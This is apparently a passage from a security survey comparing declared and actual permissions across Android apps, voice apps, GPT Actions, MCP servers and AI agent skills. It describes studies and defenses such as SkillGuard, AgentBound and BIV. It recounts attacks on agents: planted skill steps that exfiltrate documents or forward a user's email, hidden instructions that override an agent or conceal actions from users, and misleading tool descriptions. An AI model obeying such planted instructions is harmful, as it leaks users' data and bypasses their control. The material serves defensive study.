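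Google and Apple also control the operating system, so if many apps request more access than they need, either company can create a narrower alternative and require developers to use it. From 27 January 2027, Google Play will require apps that don't need broad access to contacts to use Android's contact picker, which is designed to minimize the data they collect. A yoga app that lets users send an exercise to one friend will then have no reason to request the whole address book, and a reviewer will no longer have to decide whether its description justifies the request.

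## Voice apps, browser extensions, GPT Actions and tool servers

When researchers checked Android apps, they could rely on a fixed set of permissions, an operating system that enforced them, and descriptions they could read. When they applied the same checks to other platforms, they could not always rely on all three. Chrome extensions have all three, but voice apps can get around the enforcement, GPT Actions have no fixed set of permissions, and MCP servers have neither a dependable set of permissions nor enforcement.

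### Chrome extensions, IFTTT and SmartThings

Chrome extensions request named permissions from the browser, so a checker can compare requests with descriptions much as WHYPER and AutoCog did on Android. However, data is scarce because smaller platforms have fewer apps to learn from, and labelling their descriptions from scratch takes a lot of work.

In *TKPERM*, Shezan, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce that work through transfer learning, which uses a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. They transferred knowledge from Android to Chrome extensions and two automation platforms, SmartThings and IFTTT. SmartThings is Samsung's system for controlling home devices. IFTTT connects online services and devices through short rules called recipes, such as one that creates an Evernote note when the user has a meeting in Google Calendar.

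TKPERM uses neural networks that judge whether a sentence explains a permission. The team labelled 36,193 sentences from the descriptions of 1,234 Android apps, covering nine permissions. For each permission on a new platform, TKPERM then takes four steps:

1. It tests how well a model trained on each Android permission does on the new platform's descriptions, and keeps the best. It adds the next best, and so on, until the F1 score falls.
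2. It trains a model on the Android sentences for the permissions it kept.
3. This model reads the new platform's descriptions and ranks the apps by how many sentences it accepts as explanations. People then label the sentences of the top 20 apps.
4. TKPERM copies two layers of the Android model into a new one. One layer represents the meanings of words (for instance, that "weather" is close to "forecast"), and the other combines the words of a sentence. The new model trains on 15 of the labelled apps, and the other five help to choose its settings.

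For location on Chrome, TKPERM kept Android's precise location, approximate location and contacts permissions. Shezan and colleagues explain that contacts are relevant because many apps with that permission schedule events, which often involve places.

The table gives average F1 scores. All three versions used the same amount of labelled data from the new platform.

| Platform | No transfer | Transfer, 20 random apps labelled | Transfer, 20 chosen apps labelled |
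|---|---|---|---|
| IFTTT | 84.3% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Chrome extensions | 70.6% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| SmartThings | 72.8% | 84.7% | 89.1% |

Transfer clearly helped, but the method probably needs more labels than 20 apps per permission. TKPERM's first step needs labels from the new platform to compute the F1 scores, and it comes before anyone has labelled the 20 apps. The team had these labels because they had labelled 5,663 sentences from the three platforms for their experiments. Some tests were also very small. The published scores for SmartThings locks are consistent with a single mistake in a test of 15 apps.

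TKPERM flagged 329 apps whose descriptions did not explain a permission. One was GamingHub, a Chrome extension with over 20,000 users, which put links to web games on the browser's new-tab page and requested the user's location. A less convincing example is "Tomorrow's Forecast on the way home", an IFTTT recipe that connects to the user's BMW. Shezan and colleagues call it over-privileged because neither its title nor its description mentions the car. But the recipe has to know when the user is driving home, and the car can provide that information, so the request may not have been excessive even though the developer described it poorly.

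Checking recipes also misses the access that IFTTT itself holds. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) examined the permissions IFTTT requested from the services it connects to. On one service, IFTTT could delete the user's files, although none of its triggers or actions for that service deleted anything.

Chrome extensions resemble Android apps in their permission vocabulary, enforcement and readable descriptions. They lacked only a large supply of labelled examples, so TKPERM used knowledge from Android instead. IFTTT's vocabulary differs more from Android's, which has no permission for Evernote or a BMW. TKPERM still scored 83% on Evernote and 95% on BMW, so the lack of an exact counterpart did not prevent transfer.

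### Alexa voice apps

Amazon's assistant Alexa runs voice apps by outside developers. Amazon calls these "skills" too, but they are unrelated to agent skills. A voice app can request permission to get data from Amazon, such as the user's name, email address or phone number, and Amazon releases the data only if the user consents.

Few developers use this system. For *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) collected 199,295 listings from 11 national Alexa stores in July 2020. After they removed duplicates, 112,029 apps remained, of which 2,608 (2.3%) requested a permission.

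An app without permissions can still get personal information by asking the user for it. Edu and colleagues tested 100 random apps that requested no permissions and did not link to an outside account. Of these, 45 held a conversation, and three asked for personal information. One of the three, Phone Tracker, asked for a phone number. Amazon's phone number permission protects the number stored in the user's Amazon account, but not a number the user says aloud. If three in 100 is typical, about 3,000 apps ask for data this way, which is more than use the permission system, but an estimate based on three cases is very rough.

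A phone app can also ask its user to type in a number, but a checker can inspect the app's code. Alexa apps run in Amazon's cloud or on the developer's own server, where researchers cannot read the code. *SkillDetective*, a later study, therefore says that interacting with a voice app is the only way to learn what it does.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) automated these conversations in *SkillExplorer*. Their program works out what to say to an app, uses grammar rules to interpret the app's questions, and generates answers that keep the conversation going. They ran it on 30,801 apps, 28,904 from Amazon and 1,897 from Google. They found 1,141 apps (3.7%) that requested private information without following the stores' rules for developers, and 68 that kept listening after the user told them to stop.

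The program could detect only behaviour that came up in its conversations with the apps. It did not analyse recorded audio or images, and Edu and colleagues note that it worked only with apps whose spoken names were unique, which excluded thousands. The true number of offending apps is therefore probably higher.

Developers can also collect data through account linking, which sends the user to a website to connect Alexa with another account. Edu and colleagues found 5,230 apps that used account linking, twice the number that requested permissions. They went through the linking process for 70 of these apps, and 65 asked for personal data outside Amazon's permission system. GCSE Revision, an app for British school pupils, had permission to obtain the user's name and email address, but its linking page also asked for a postal address.

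Edu and colleagues checked by hand whether privacy policies accounted for each permission requested by 1,758 apps in the five English-language stores. The policy covered every permission for 1,010 apps, covered them only partly or vaguely for 306, and was missing or irrelevant for 442. The last two groups make up 43% of the apps.

They then trained a program, SkillVet, to make the same comparison, using 10,409 sentences from Alexa privacy policies, supplemented with sentences from Android policies about data such as email addresses and locations. It gave the right answer for 93% of 972 apps not used in training.

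A match with the privacy policy shows that a request for data was disclosed, but not that the data was needed. One hospital's chatbot gave employees a daily Covid-19 questionnaire and requested their location and postal code, although the web version asked for neither.

Alexa still had a vocabulary for requested access and readable text from developers, so researchers could still check whether a developer had explained the collection of phone numbers. Alexa enforced permissions only for data that Amazon already held. Researchers used test conversations instead of code analysis, but these provide weaker evidence than an Android manifest because a conversation reveals only some of what the app asks for.

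### GPT Actions

The developer of a GPT Action must list and describe each item of data that the outside service receives. A checker can read this list without holding a conversation, but developers write the descriptions in their own words. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, gathered 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024 and found 40,261 data descriptions. A request for location could appear as "the geographical location for the search", "city, state (Required)" or a French phrase for the name of a municipality.

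Before counting anything, the team needed a list of data types. They started with the types that Google Play lists for Android developers, and three reviewers extended the list to 79 while labelling 1,000 descriptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then sorted all the descriptions but found no suitable type for 35% of them. A second model proposed more types, and the reviewers accepted 66, for a total of 145, but 8% of the descriptions still fitted none. In a check of 2,013 random descriptions, GPT-4o chose the right type about 92% of the time.

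Nearly half the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among the GPTs with Actions, 46.5% collected search queries, 6.5% email addresses and 2.3% GPS coordinates. 9.1% collected credentials such as passwords and access keys, although OpenAI prohibited this. Some used the credentials to manage online services for the user, so checking purpose alone might have allowed the collection.

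A GPT Action can receive more data than it needs. In Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes, one Action looked up recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. Another, from an advertising company, received the user's whole message, including health details. Advertising libraries cause the same problem in phone apps, but in GPTs no permission separates the recipe details from the rest of the message. A field for the user's query can hold anything the user has written, so a checker can learn little from the field's description about how sensitive the contents will be.

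Wu and colleagues also used a language model to compare each item of data an Action collected with the Action's privacy policy. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered all the data they collected, even when vague statements were counted. Almost half had a policy that covered more than half the data. Many policies could not have covered much, because developers had linked to empty pages or to other companies' policies, such as Google's.

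The 5.8% figure is probably too low. Two reviewers checked the model's judgments on 625 items and found 87.4% of them correct. The model flagged 98.8% of the missing or wrong disclosures, and 86.6% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 150 of the 625 items were properly disclosed and that the model wrongly flagged nearly half of them. One wrong flag is enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%. Wu and colleagues found that many errors involved search queries, the most common type of data, because the model failed to match them to broad phrases such as "all user input".

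Requests in GPT Actions were thus still readable, but they no longer used a fixed vocabulary. The researchers substituted their own 145 types for their study, but these didn't bind developers or OpenAI. OpenAI relied on policies instead of technical enforcement, and these prevented little, as shown by the Actions that collected passwords.

### MCP servers

An MCP server describes each of its tools in ordinary language, and the agent's model chooses among them without access to their code. The protocol does not check whether the descriptions are accurate, and many servers run on the user's computer with broad privileges.

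Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, built MCPDiFF, a program that checks this from the code. It starts from the functions that no other function calls and follows each chain of calls to its end. A language model summarizes what each chain does and the features described in the server's README and manifest. MCPDiFF converts these summaries into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, then uses them to estimate how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. It ignores over-declarations because Li and colleagues were looking for hidden functions.

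They applied MCPDiFF to 10,240 servers from several marketplaces. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Match between documentation and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues treat the servers in the last two rows, between 13% and 14% of the total, as substantial mismatches. One server, longport-mcp, offered access to a financial trading service, but its documentation did not mention that it could submit and cancel orders. Another, mcpx-py, was supposedly a general development framework but contained an undocumented function that could shut down any program on the computer.

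The percentages are a poor measure of danger because they give every feature equal weight. A server with ten documented features and one hidden trading function would match at 91% and fall into the second row. MCPDiFF reads the README, but the agent's model reads the tool list, where a function missing from the README may appear under a clear name.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with the tool list instead. Its program, DCIChecker, collects the code behind each tool, including helper functions up to three calls away. It asks a language model whether the code and description are consistent, then asks separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to decide between them.

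The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 manually checked tools, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches, with 96% precision. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but precision fell to 79%. The combined method found 97% of the mismatches, with 96% precision.

DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%), across 35% of the 2,214 servers. It probably missed more than its recall on the 400 test tools suggests, because the researchers chose 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Five of the 200 it passed were mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 400 mismatches among the roughly 15,000 tools it passed in the full collection, and its recall there would be about 83%.

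Shi and colleagues also rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published description, and it caught 90 of the 197 mismatches in the test set. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the most common mismatch in their full collection, at 35%, was a tool that claimed to do more than it did. On artificial examples, the rebuilt MCPDiFF caught only 11 of 40 such exaggerated claims, compared with 38 of 40 undisclosed data leaks.

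An exaggerated claim can be dangerous when it concerns a safeguard. One tool for a cryptocurrency exchange was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found a more ordinary error, a description that gave the wrong meaning for one of a tool's inputs, in 3,449 cases among 10,831 servers.

MCP has a few standard safety annotations, which a developer can use to indicate, for example, that a tool only reads data, but they are optional. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 servers at random and found the annotations missing from 58.8% of the tools it could examine. A checker therefore can't rely on them as it does on Android's permissions, though permission manifests for MCP servers could provide a fuller list of permissions.

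Of the three elements, only the readable description remains fully in use. Language models that compare the description with the code have replaced the permission map and the fixed vocabulary. Shi and colleagues point out that the description also matters more than it did on phones, because the agent's model acts on it directly. One tool in their study was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. An agent told to keep a confidential contract on the user's computer could choose that tool because of its description and upload the contract.

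## Permission declarations in agent skills

An agent skill has one optional field that looks like a permission request, `allowed-tools`. Unlike an Android permission, it restricts nothing, so the skill can still use tools that its author didn't list.

### What allowed-tools does

The Agent Skills specification defines allowed-tools as an optional list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". Its example includes Read, the tool for reading files, and Bash(git:*), which covers any command of the version-control program git run from the Bash command line. According to the specification, the field is experimental and support may vary between agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", citing this field as an example.

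According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the `allowed-tools` field in Claude Code lists tools that Claude can use without asking for approval once the user invokes the skill. A skill for saving changes to code might list three git commands, for example. The approval lasts until the user sends the next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Every other tool remains available under the user's ordinary settings. If the formatting skill listed only the tool for reading files, Claude could still run the script that reads credentials, and the user's settings would determine whether a prompt appeared first.

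The skill's author decides what goes in the list, and Anthropic warns that "A skill can grant itself broad tool access". If a skill came with a code repository, Claude Code applies its list even when running unattended in a folder the user has never marked as trusted.

The allowed-tools field matters most for commands that an author embeds in SKILL.md to run before Claude reads the text. Claude Code doesn't ask the user about these commands. Outside its automatic mode, it cancels the skill unless something already allows the command. An entry in allowed-tools counts as permission, so an author can write a command and approve it in the same file. The user's rules still take precedence if they block the command or require a prompt, and an organization can make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills.

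Claude Code's disallowed-tools field restricts a skill by removing the listed tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. This can stop a well-meant skill from using tools it shouldn't, but a malicious author would leave the field out. The field isn't part of the open standard, and claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain it.

Even the allowed-tools field does not work in all of Anthropic's products. In May 2026, Anthropic documented that it had no effect when developers ran skills through the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a general design for agent products in which the product decides what an agent may do and treats a skill's declaration as only one input to that decision.

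### What skills can do and what they declare

Pandey and colleagues measured how skill authors use the field by scanning 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence of. They then sorted the model's 70 labels into eleven groups.

Half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials, with some overlap between these groups. The 397 skills with both credential and network access had the access needed to steal a password, though that doesn't mean they did.

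The team also ran nearly every skill once in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Only about one in twelve used a shell there, because a single run exercises few of a skill's capabilities. The team therefore compared declarations with the capabilities inferred from the files.

Most skills with far-reaching capabilities did not appear malicious. The scanner scored each skill separately for signs of malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how serious the consequences of its capabilities could be. It classified 338 skills (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious and rated the exposure of 1,621 as high or critical. Of those 1,621, it classified 1,306 as benign. The team read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats. A malware check would therefore pass most of the skills whose capabilities a user might want to know about.

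Of the 6,061 skills whose metadata the scanner could parse, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the capabilities inferred for each skill, using five kinds of capability that the metadata's tools field can express.

| The declaration | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the inferred capabilities | 166 | 22% |
| Only leaves capabilities out | 300 | 39% |
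| Only includes capabilities the skill lacks | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 declarations (59%) left something out and 304 (39%) included something unnecessary.

Skill authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often over-declared file reading. Pandey and colleagues suggest that authors remember concrete actions and miss diffuse ones. Habit may also play a part, since agents read files in almost any task. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) found that 100 of the 163 research skills in a library declared tools. Of those 100, 99 listed file reading and 94 listed a shell, so the lists reveal little about how the skills differ.

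The field has no term for credentials or environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the computer and that often include access keys. A skill's author can mention such needs in a separate free-text field, but a program can't reliably check that text against code. Pandey and colleagues excluded credentials and environment variables from the comparison because every skill that used them would otherwise have counted as under-declared. The formatting skill could therefore read the user's passwords and still count as a match if it declared its shell command.

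ClawHub skills declared tools more often than skillsmp skills (17.7% compared with 9.9%), but their declarations were also more often incomplete (88% compared with 31%). Some of this gap may exist because skillsmp appears to have more skills that contain only writing advice and so have no capabilities to omit. One publisher also supplied 266 of the skills in the study, so a single author's habits could noticeably change a marketplace's figure.

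The accuracy figures depend on the scanner. If its model wrongly infers that a skill can use the network, a declaration that correctly leaves out network access is counted as incomplete. The paper gives no error rate for the capability labels, and the team read 140 skills but checked only for missed threats. The sandbox runs offer some support for the figures. Of 91 skills that declared permissions and used a comparable capability, 54 used one they had not declared. But the agent running a skill also uses tools on its own, so the skill may not have caused all of this activity.

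The team chose skills by popularity rather than at random and left out both the most popular and the unused ones, so the percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole. Several authors work for Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The finding that few skills declare any tools is more reliable, because it requires only reading the metadata.

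### Why omissions became common

Android developers soon notice a missing permission because it causes failures, but an unnecessary one does not. When researchers examined published apps with tools such as Stowaway, developers had already fixed most of the missing permissions, and the unnecessary ones remained.

A skill can still work when its list of declared tools is wrong. If the author leaves out a tool, the user may see an extra permission prompt, but the author may never see it if their own settings already allow the tool. Authors can also add functions to a skill's script without having to update the list.

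Over-requests are still common, however. Stowaway flagged 36% of apps, and Pandey and colleagues found unnecessary entries in 39% of declarations. The methods are too different for a close comparison, but omissions appear to have added to the problem of over-requests rather than replaced it.

Some omissions may be deliberate. The allowed-tools field lists what the agent may do without asking, so an author who includes file reading but not shell access may want the user to approve each shell command. The study counts this cautious choice as under-declaration, though Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the specification does not require a complete list of capabilities. The 59% figure therefore shows that allowed-tools is a poor inventory of what skills can do, but not that 59% of authors used it wrongly.

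Wu, Li and Liu consider under-declaration more dangerous than over-declaration, which makes sense when a reviewer relies on the declaration to learn what a skill does. In Claude Code, though, adding an unnecessary tool to allowed-tools removes the permission prompts for that tool, while leaving a tool out keeps them in place. If a malicious instruction reached the agent during that turn, the agent could then use the unnecessary tool without the user noticing.

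### An Android-like manifest for skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a manifest that limits what a skill can do. Its permissions fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, program execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and context. They are more specific than a list of tools; for example, fetching a web page and posting data to one are separate permissions. For each permission, the manifest states whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user, and it can add limits, such as restricting access to a particular folder.

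SkillGuard enforces the manifest while the agent works:

1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in its manifest to a list for the session.
2. Before each tool call, the agent product pauses and passes the call to SkillGuard. SkillGuard translates the tool's name into a permission and looks for an entry on the list that covers the call.
3. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the entry's original limits, so it doesn't extend to other folders.
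4. If the call is a shell command, a small agent with read-only access examines the command and any scripts it refers to. It lists the permissions they need, and SkillGuard checks each of them. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

Without the fourth step, permission to use a shell would cover nearly everything. In one test, an attacker added a plausible backup step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script, file_backup.py, that sent the user's document to the attacker's server. The manifest allowed the skill to read files but not to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script. SkillGuard could stop the formatting skill in the same way if that skill's manifest did not include access to secrets. However, this depends on a language model correctly identifying what the script does, and Pan and colleagues do not report how often it fails.

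The team checked whether their list had enough permissions by examining 1,260 skills from skillsmp, 20 from each of its 63 categories. Two of the researchers read each skill and noted every resource that its instructions told the agent to use, such as a file or a web service. They found such instructions in 784 skills. All but one of the 1,408 resources they recorded fitted a type already on the list (99.93%).

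That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because types such as "file" and "external API" are so broad that few resources could fall outside them. The researchers also counted only what the instructions explicitly told the agent to do, so a script that read credentials without the instructions mentioning it would not have affected the result.

### How well SkillGuard stopped attacks

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SkillInject, a public collection that pairs safe skills with versions containing planted attacks. Some attacks, like the backup step, were contextual, meaning they blended into the skill's normal work. Others were obvious. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with and without SkillGuard.

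| Agent and model | Contextual attacks | Obvious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful obvious attacks but reduced successful contextual attacks by less than half. The choice of agent and model made a larger difference than SkillGuard. Fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Code without SkillGuard than against Gemini CLI with it, partly because Claude Code refused suspicious instructions more often and partly because it failed more tasks.

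The test automatically approved every confirmation request for a declared permission. A real user might refuse some of these requests, so Pan and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the protection. But the manifests made the test easier, because two of the researchers wrote them after studying the safe version of each skill. The results therefore apply to an attacker who tampers with a good skill without changing its manifest. An attacker who published their own skill could write a manifest that included permission to post data.

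Some attacks needed no extra permission. One altered email skill included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The manifest already permitted the skill to send email, so SkillGuard allowed the forwarding. Another attack changed politically sensitive words in a document, using the same file permissions as ordinary editing. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to named websites. This would help against unknown servers, but probably not against the forwarded emails, which can go through the same email service as legitimate ones.

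SkillGuard also increased the agents' token use by an average of 24.7%. With SkillGuard, Codex CLI took almost twice as long because it tried new plans after a refusal, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop.

More seriously, SkillGuard reduced the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's legitimate task, from 87.1% to 80.6% under contextual attacks. The entire drop came from Codex CLI, which completed 40 of 41 tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it. Pan and colleagues attribute such failures to permissions missing from the manifests.

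### AgentBound and MCP servers

Enforcement is simpler for an MCP server because it runs as a separate program. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2025) adapts Android's permissions into a manifest for these servers. The developer lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and the user approves the details, such as a particular folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks all other access.

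This protection works even if no one understands the server's code. One malicious server in the tests supposedly used Google Maps but built a different address from numeric codes while it ran. The container allowed connections only to Google's address, so the attack failed. Like SkillGuard, AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within the approved access.

A skill has no such natural boundary. A container can confine its scripts, but the agent also follows the skill's instructions using its own tools, which that container doesn't cover. Putting the whole agent in a container would impose the same limits on every skill and on everything else the user asks for.

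Bühler and colleagues also tested whether language models could write the manifests. For 48 servers, the generated lists closely matched the researchers' own, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. The team had sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 popular servers, including these 48. About three-quarters did not reply, 17 accepted the manifest as correct, and four rejected it. The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on 21 replies. Some of the projects may have been inactive, but the low response suggests that developers may not be interested even in a ready-made manifest.

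### Would more permissions make declarations more honest?

By late August 2026, the skills standard's public repository had four proposals for fields covering environment settings, credentials, capabilities or required permissions, all still open. Such fields would help honest authors, who can currently say only in prose that a skill needs an access key. Many authors are probably honest, since most of the high-exposure skills that Pandey and colleagues found seemed benign.

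Adding permission fields gives skill authors no reason to fill them in. Almost nine in ten leave the existing field blank, and declarations were less accurate in the marketplace that had more of them. Pandey and colleagues leave open whether new fields would change what authors declare or only what they are able to declare.

Enforcement would give skill authors a reason to declare permissions, as the failed Codex tasks show. If a skill stops working because its manifest lacks a permission, users will complain and the author will add it. But nobody is likely to complain about an unneeded permission. The same imbalance led to over-requests on Android, and it may be stronger for skills. An agent can carry out the same instructions in different ways, so an author can't test every route and has good reason to request extra permissions just in case.

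Permission lists will therefore probably get longer unless something discourages unnecessary requests. Prompts discourage them only weakly, because users who see frequent warnings learn to ignore them, and SkillGuard classes more than half of the permissions that the 784 skills needed as "dangerous". Some developers who reviewed AgentBound manifests suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, so that users could refuse the optional ones without breaking the server.

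Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor describe each skill's capabilities from its files and tie the description to a particular version of the skill. The skill's author would then no longer control the description, but it could still contain errors. For example, one of AgentBound's generated manifests included file reading for a server that only contacted web services.

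Even a manifest that lists more permissions than a skill needs would be useful if the agent product enforced it. The formatting skill's developer would have to either leave out the permission to read credentials, which would make the script fail, or declare it, which would let everyone see that a document formatter requests the user's passwords. A reviewer could then compare the requested permissions with the skill's description, as researchers have done for Android apps since WHYPER.

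## Comparing declared and actual capabilities across 49,943 skills

Almost nine in ten skill authors leave the allowed-tools field blank, so a checker has to infer a skill's declared capabilities from the rest of what its author wrote. Wu, Li and Liu, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system that does this, called Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV). They published the paper in May 2026 and revised it in November.

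BIV is the closest successor to description checks such as WHYPER, which started from a permission in the manifest and looked for a sentence in the app's description that explained it. Skills have no such manifest, so BIV compares two lists of capabilities, one drawn from what the author says about the skill and the other from its code and instructions.

### The declared set and the actual set

For a skill s, the declared set D(s) contains the capabilities that its metadata communicates, and the actual set A(s) contains those in its code and instructions. Both draw on the same fixed list of 29 capabilities. Two differences follow, where the backslash means "without":

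U(s) = A(s) \ D(s), the under-declarations

O(s) = D(s) \ A(s), the over-declarations

Suppose a skill's author wrote in its metadata that it converts images by running a program installed on the computer. The author has since rewritten the script to do the conversion itself. The script also reads an access key from environment variables and sends data to a web server.

| Capability | In D | In A | Result |
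|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Write files | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Run other programs | Yes | No | Over-declaration |
| Read secret environment variables | No | Yes | Under-declaration |
| Send data over the network | No | Yes | Under-declaration |

So U = {read secret environment variables, send data over the network} and O = {run other programs}. BIV would count three deviations.

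Deciding which capabilities belong in each set takes judgment, although comparing the sets does not. The table assumes that "converts images" declares reading and writing files. A stricter reader might object that the metadata never mentions files. Running programs would then be the only capability in D, and the same skill would have five deviations.

*Trust No Skill*, an account of the method by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, says that a skill passes if its declared set contains its actual set, so U is empty. But it also describes over-declaration as a failure, and the registry figures count deviations in both directions.

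### How BIV fills the two sets

The list has seven capabilities for the file system, four for the network, four for running programs, and three each for environment variables, encoding and credentials. The remaining five are "instruction-level threats", such as directions that override the agent's other instructions or conceal something from the user.

Reading the instructions matters because attackers use them heavily. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found 632 vulnerabilities in 157 malicious skills, and 84% of them were in SKILL.md files rather than in scripts. An author can also hide an order to the agent in a metadata field, so BIV sorts text by what it does and not by which file it is in. It then works in three stages:

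1. For the declared set, a parser reads the structured metadata fields, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads the descriptions and lists the capabilities they imply. D includes whatever either of them finds.
2. For the code, BIV looks for operations on its list and for chains that carry data from a source to a destination. In Python, it follows data from one function to another. In JavaScript and shell scripts, it searches each file for known patterns.
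3. For the instructions, Claude reads the prose and lists the capabilities the agent would use, along with any attempts to take control of the agent. These join the capabilities from the code in A.

In the image converter, the second stage might find this chain:

secret environment variable → base64 encoding → network

Base64 is a common way to write data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Reading a key, encoding text and contacting a server are each normal, but a skill that does all three could steal the key. BIV flags four such combinations: reading data and sending it out, downloading a file and running it, decoding hidden text and running it as code, and moving file contents to an undeclared destination.

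The chains are less reliable outside Python. For JavaScript and shell scripts, BIV reports a chain only if the source and the destination appear in the same file, so it misses chains in which one file reads a key and another sends it. It could also link two unrelated lines, such as one that reads a key and one that checks for updates.

Language models sometimes invent findings, so three filters check what Claude reports. The first rejects an answer that just repeats the list of capabilities. The second requires a quotation for each capability and deletes the claim if the quotation doesn't appear in the skill, which removed 5.7% of claims. The third applies to high-risk capabilities and checks for relevant keywords near the quotation.

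These filters can catch an invented passage but not a misreading of a real one. For the first version of the paper, a panel of three language models reviewed 167 capability decisions from 69 skills. A majority of the panel agreed with 68.9% of the capabilities BIV had found. Claude Opus 4.6, which was on the panel and had also done the extraction, agreed with 84.4%. The panel also judged that BIV had missed about a third of the capabilities present. No person checked a sample of this kind.

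### Deviations in the OpenClaw registry

Wu, Li and Liu ran BIV on 49,943 skills they had copied in early 2026 from the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found 250,706 deviations, about five per skill. Slightly more than half, 135,187, were under-declarations.

The paper's headline figure is that 80.0% of skills had at least one deviation, but a footnote gives 91.0%. To group the deviations, the team used a language model to summarize each one in a sentence or two and a clustering program to sort the summaries into 137 groups. About a third of the deviations fit no group. The 80.0% figure leaves out skills whose deviations were all in that third, and it counts skills with the same name only once. The 91.0% figure includes every skill and every deviation, so it better measures how many skills have a mismatch by BIV's standard.

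Under that standard, if the metadata doesn't mention a capability, BIV leaves it out of D and counts any use of it as an under-declaration. Most skill metadata doesn't mention most capabilities. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the same registry for signs of 12 kinds of privileged capability, looking first for a metadata field that declared each one and then for text that suggested it. Only 450 of the 153,986 signs they found came from metadata fields.

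Skill authors often have no reason to mention a capability. If the image converter uses base64 to embed a picture in a web page, the encoding is part of the job and few users would want to read about it, but BIV would still record an undeclared encoding capability. BIV's percentages are higher than the 59% under-declaration rate from Pandey and colleagues partly because BIV counts credentials and environment variables, which they left out.

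A missing declaration is more informative when the format has a specific field for it, because the omission can then be identified as a mistake. OpenClaw's *skill format* has fields for the environment variables and command-line programs that a skill requires. According to OpenClaw's *Get started*, the registry flags a mismatch if a skill's code uses a variable that its author has not declared, such as the access key for a to-do list service.

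The 80.0% and 91.0% figures therefore mostly measure how little authors write. BIV checks whether the metadata mentions a capability, not whether the skill's job requires it, so the figures don't show that four in five skills exceed their purpose.

The registry has also changed a great deal since these figures were collected. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 skills there in June 2026, 63% of them created in March and April.

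### Sorting oversights from attacks

To find out why skills deviated, Wu, Li and Liu gave each deviation one of 36 labels, such as "documentation error", "legitimate helper" or "credential theft". They used fixed rules to label the cases they considered clear and Claude Opus 4.6 to label the rest. The model read all of a skill's deviations together so that it could detect an attack spread over several steps.

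The classifier labelled 163,754 deviations and attributed 81.1% to oversights by developers and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Data theft and espionage made up 60% of the adversarial group. These are shares of deviations, and a single skill can have many. The classifier also predicted that 8.8% of skills were malicious and that 5.0% contained a multi-stage attack.

The larger group, labelled "oversight", also includes deviations that the classifier labelled ambiguous, so some of them may not be oversights. The remaining 86,952 deviations, more than a third of the total, got no usable label.

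The adversarial share varied widely with the kind of capability. The figures in this table cover under-declarations only.

| Undeclared capability | Share labelled adversarial |
|---|---|
| Instruction-level threats | 96% |
| Credentials | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Running programs | 12% |
| File system | 10% |
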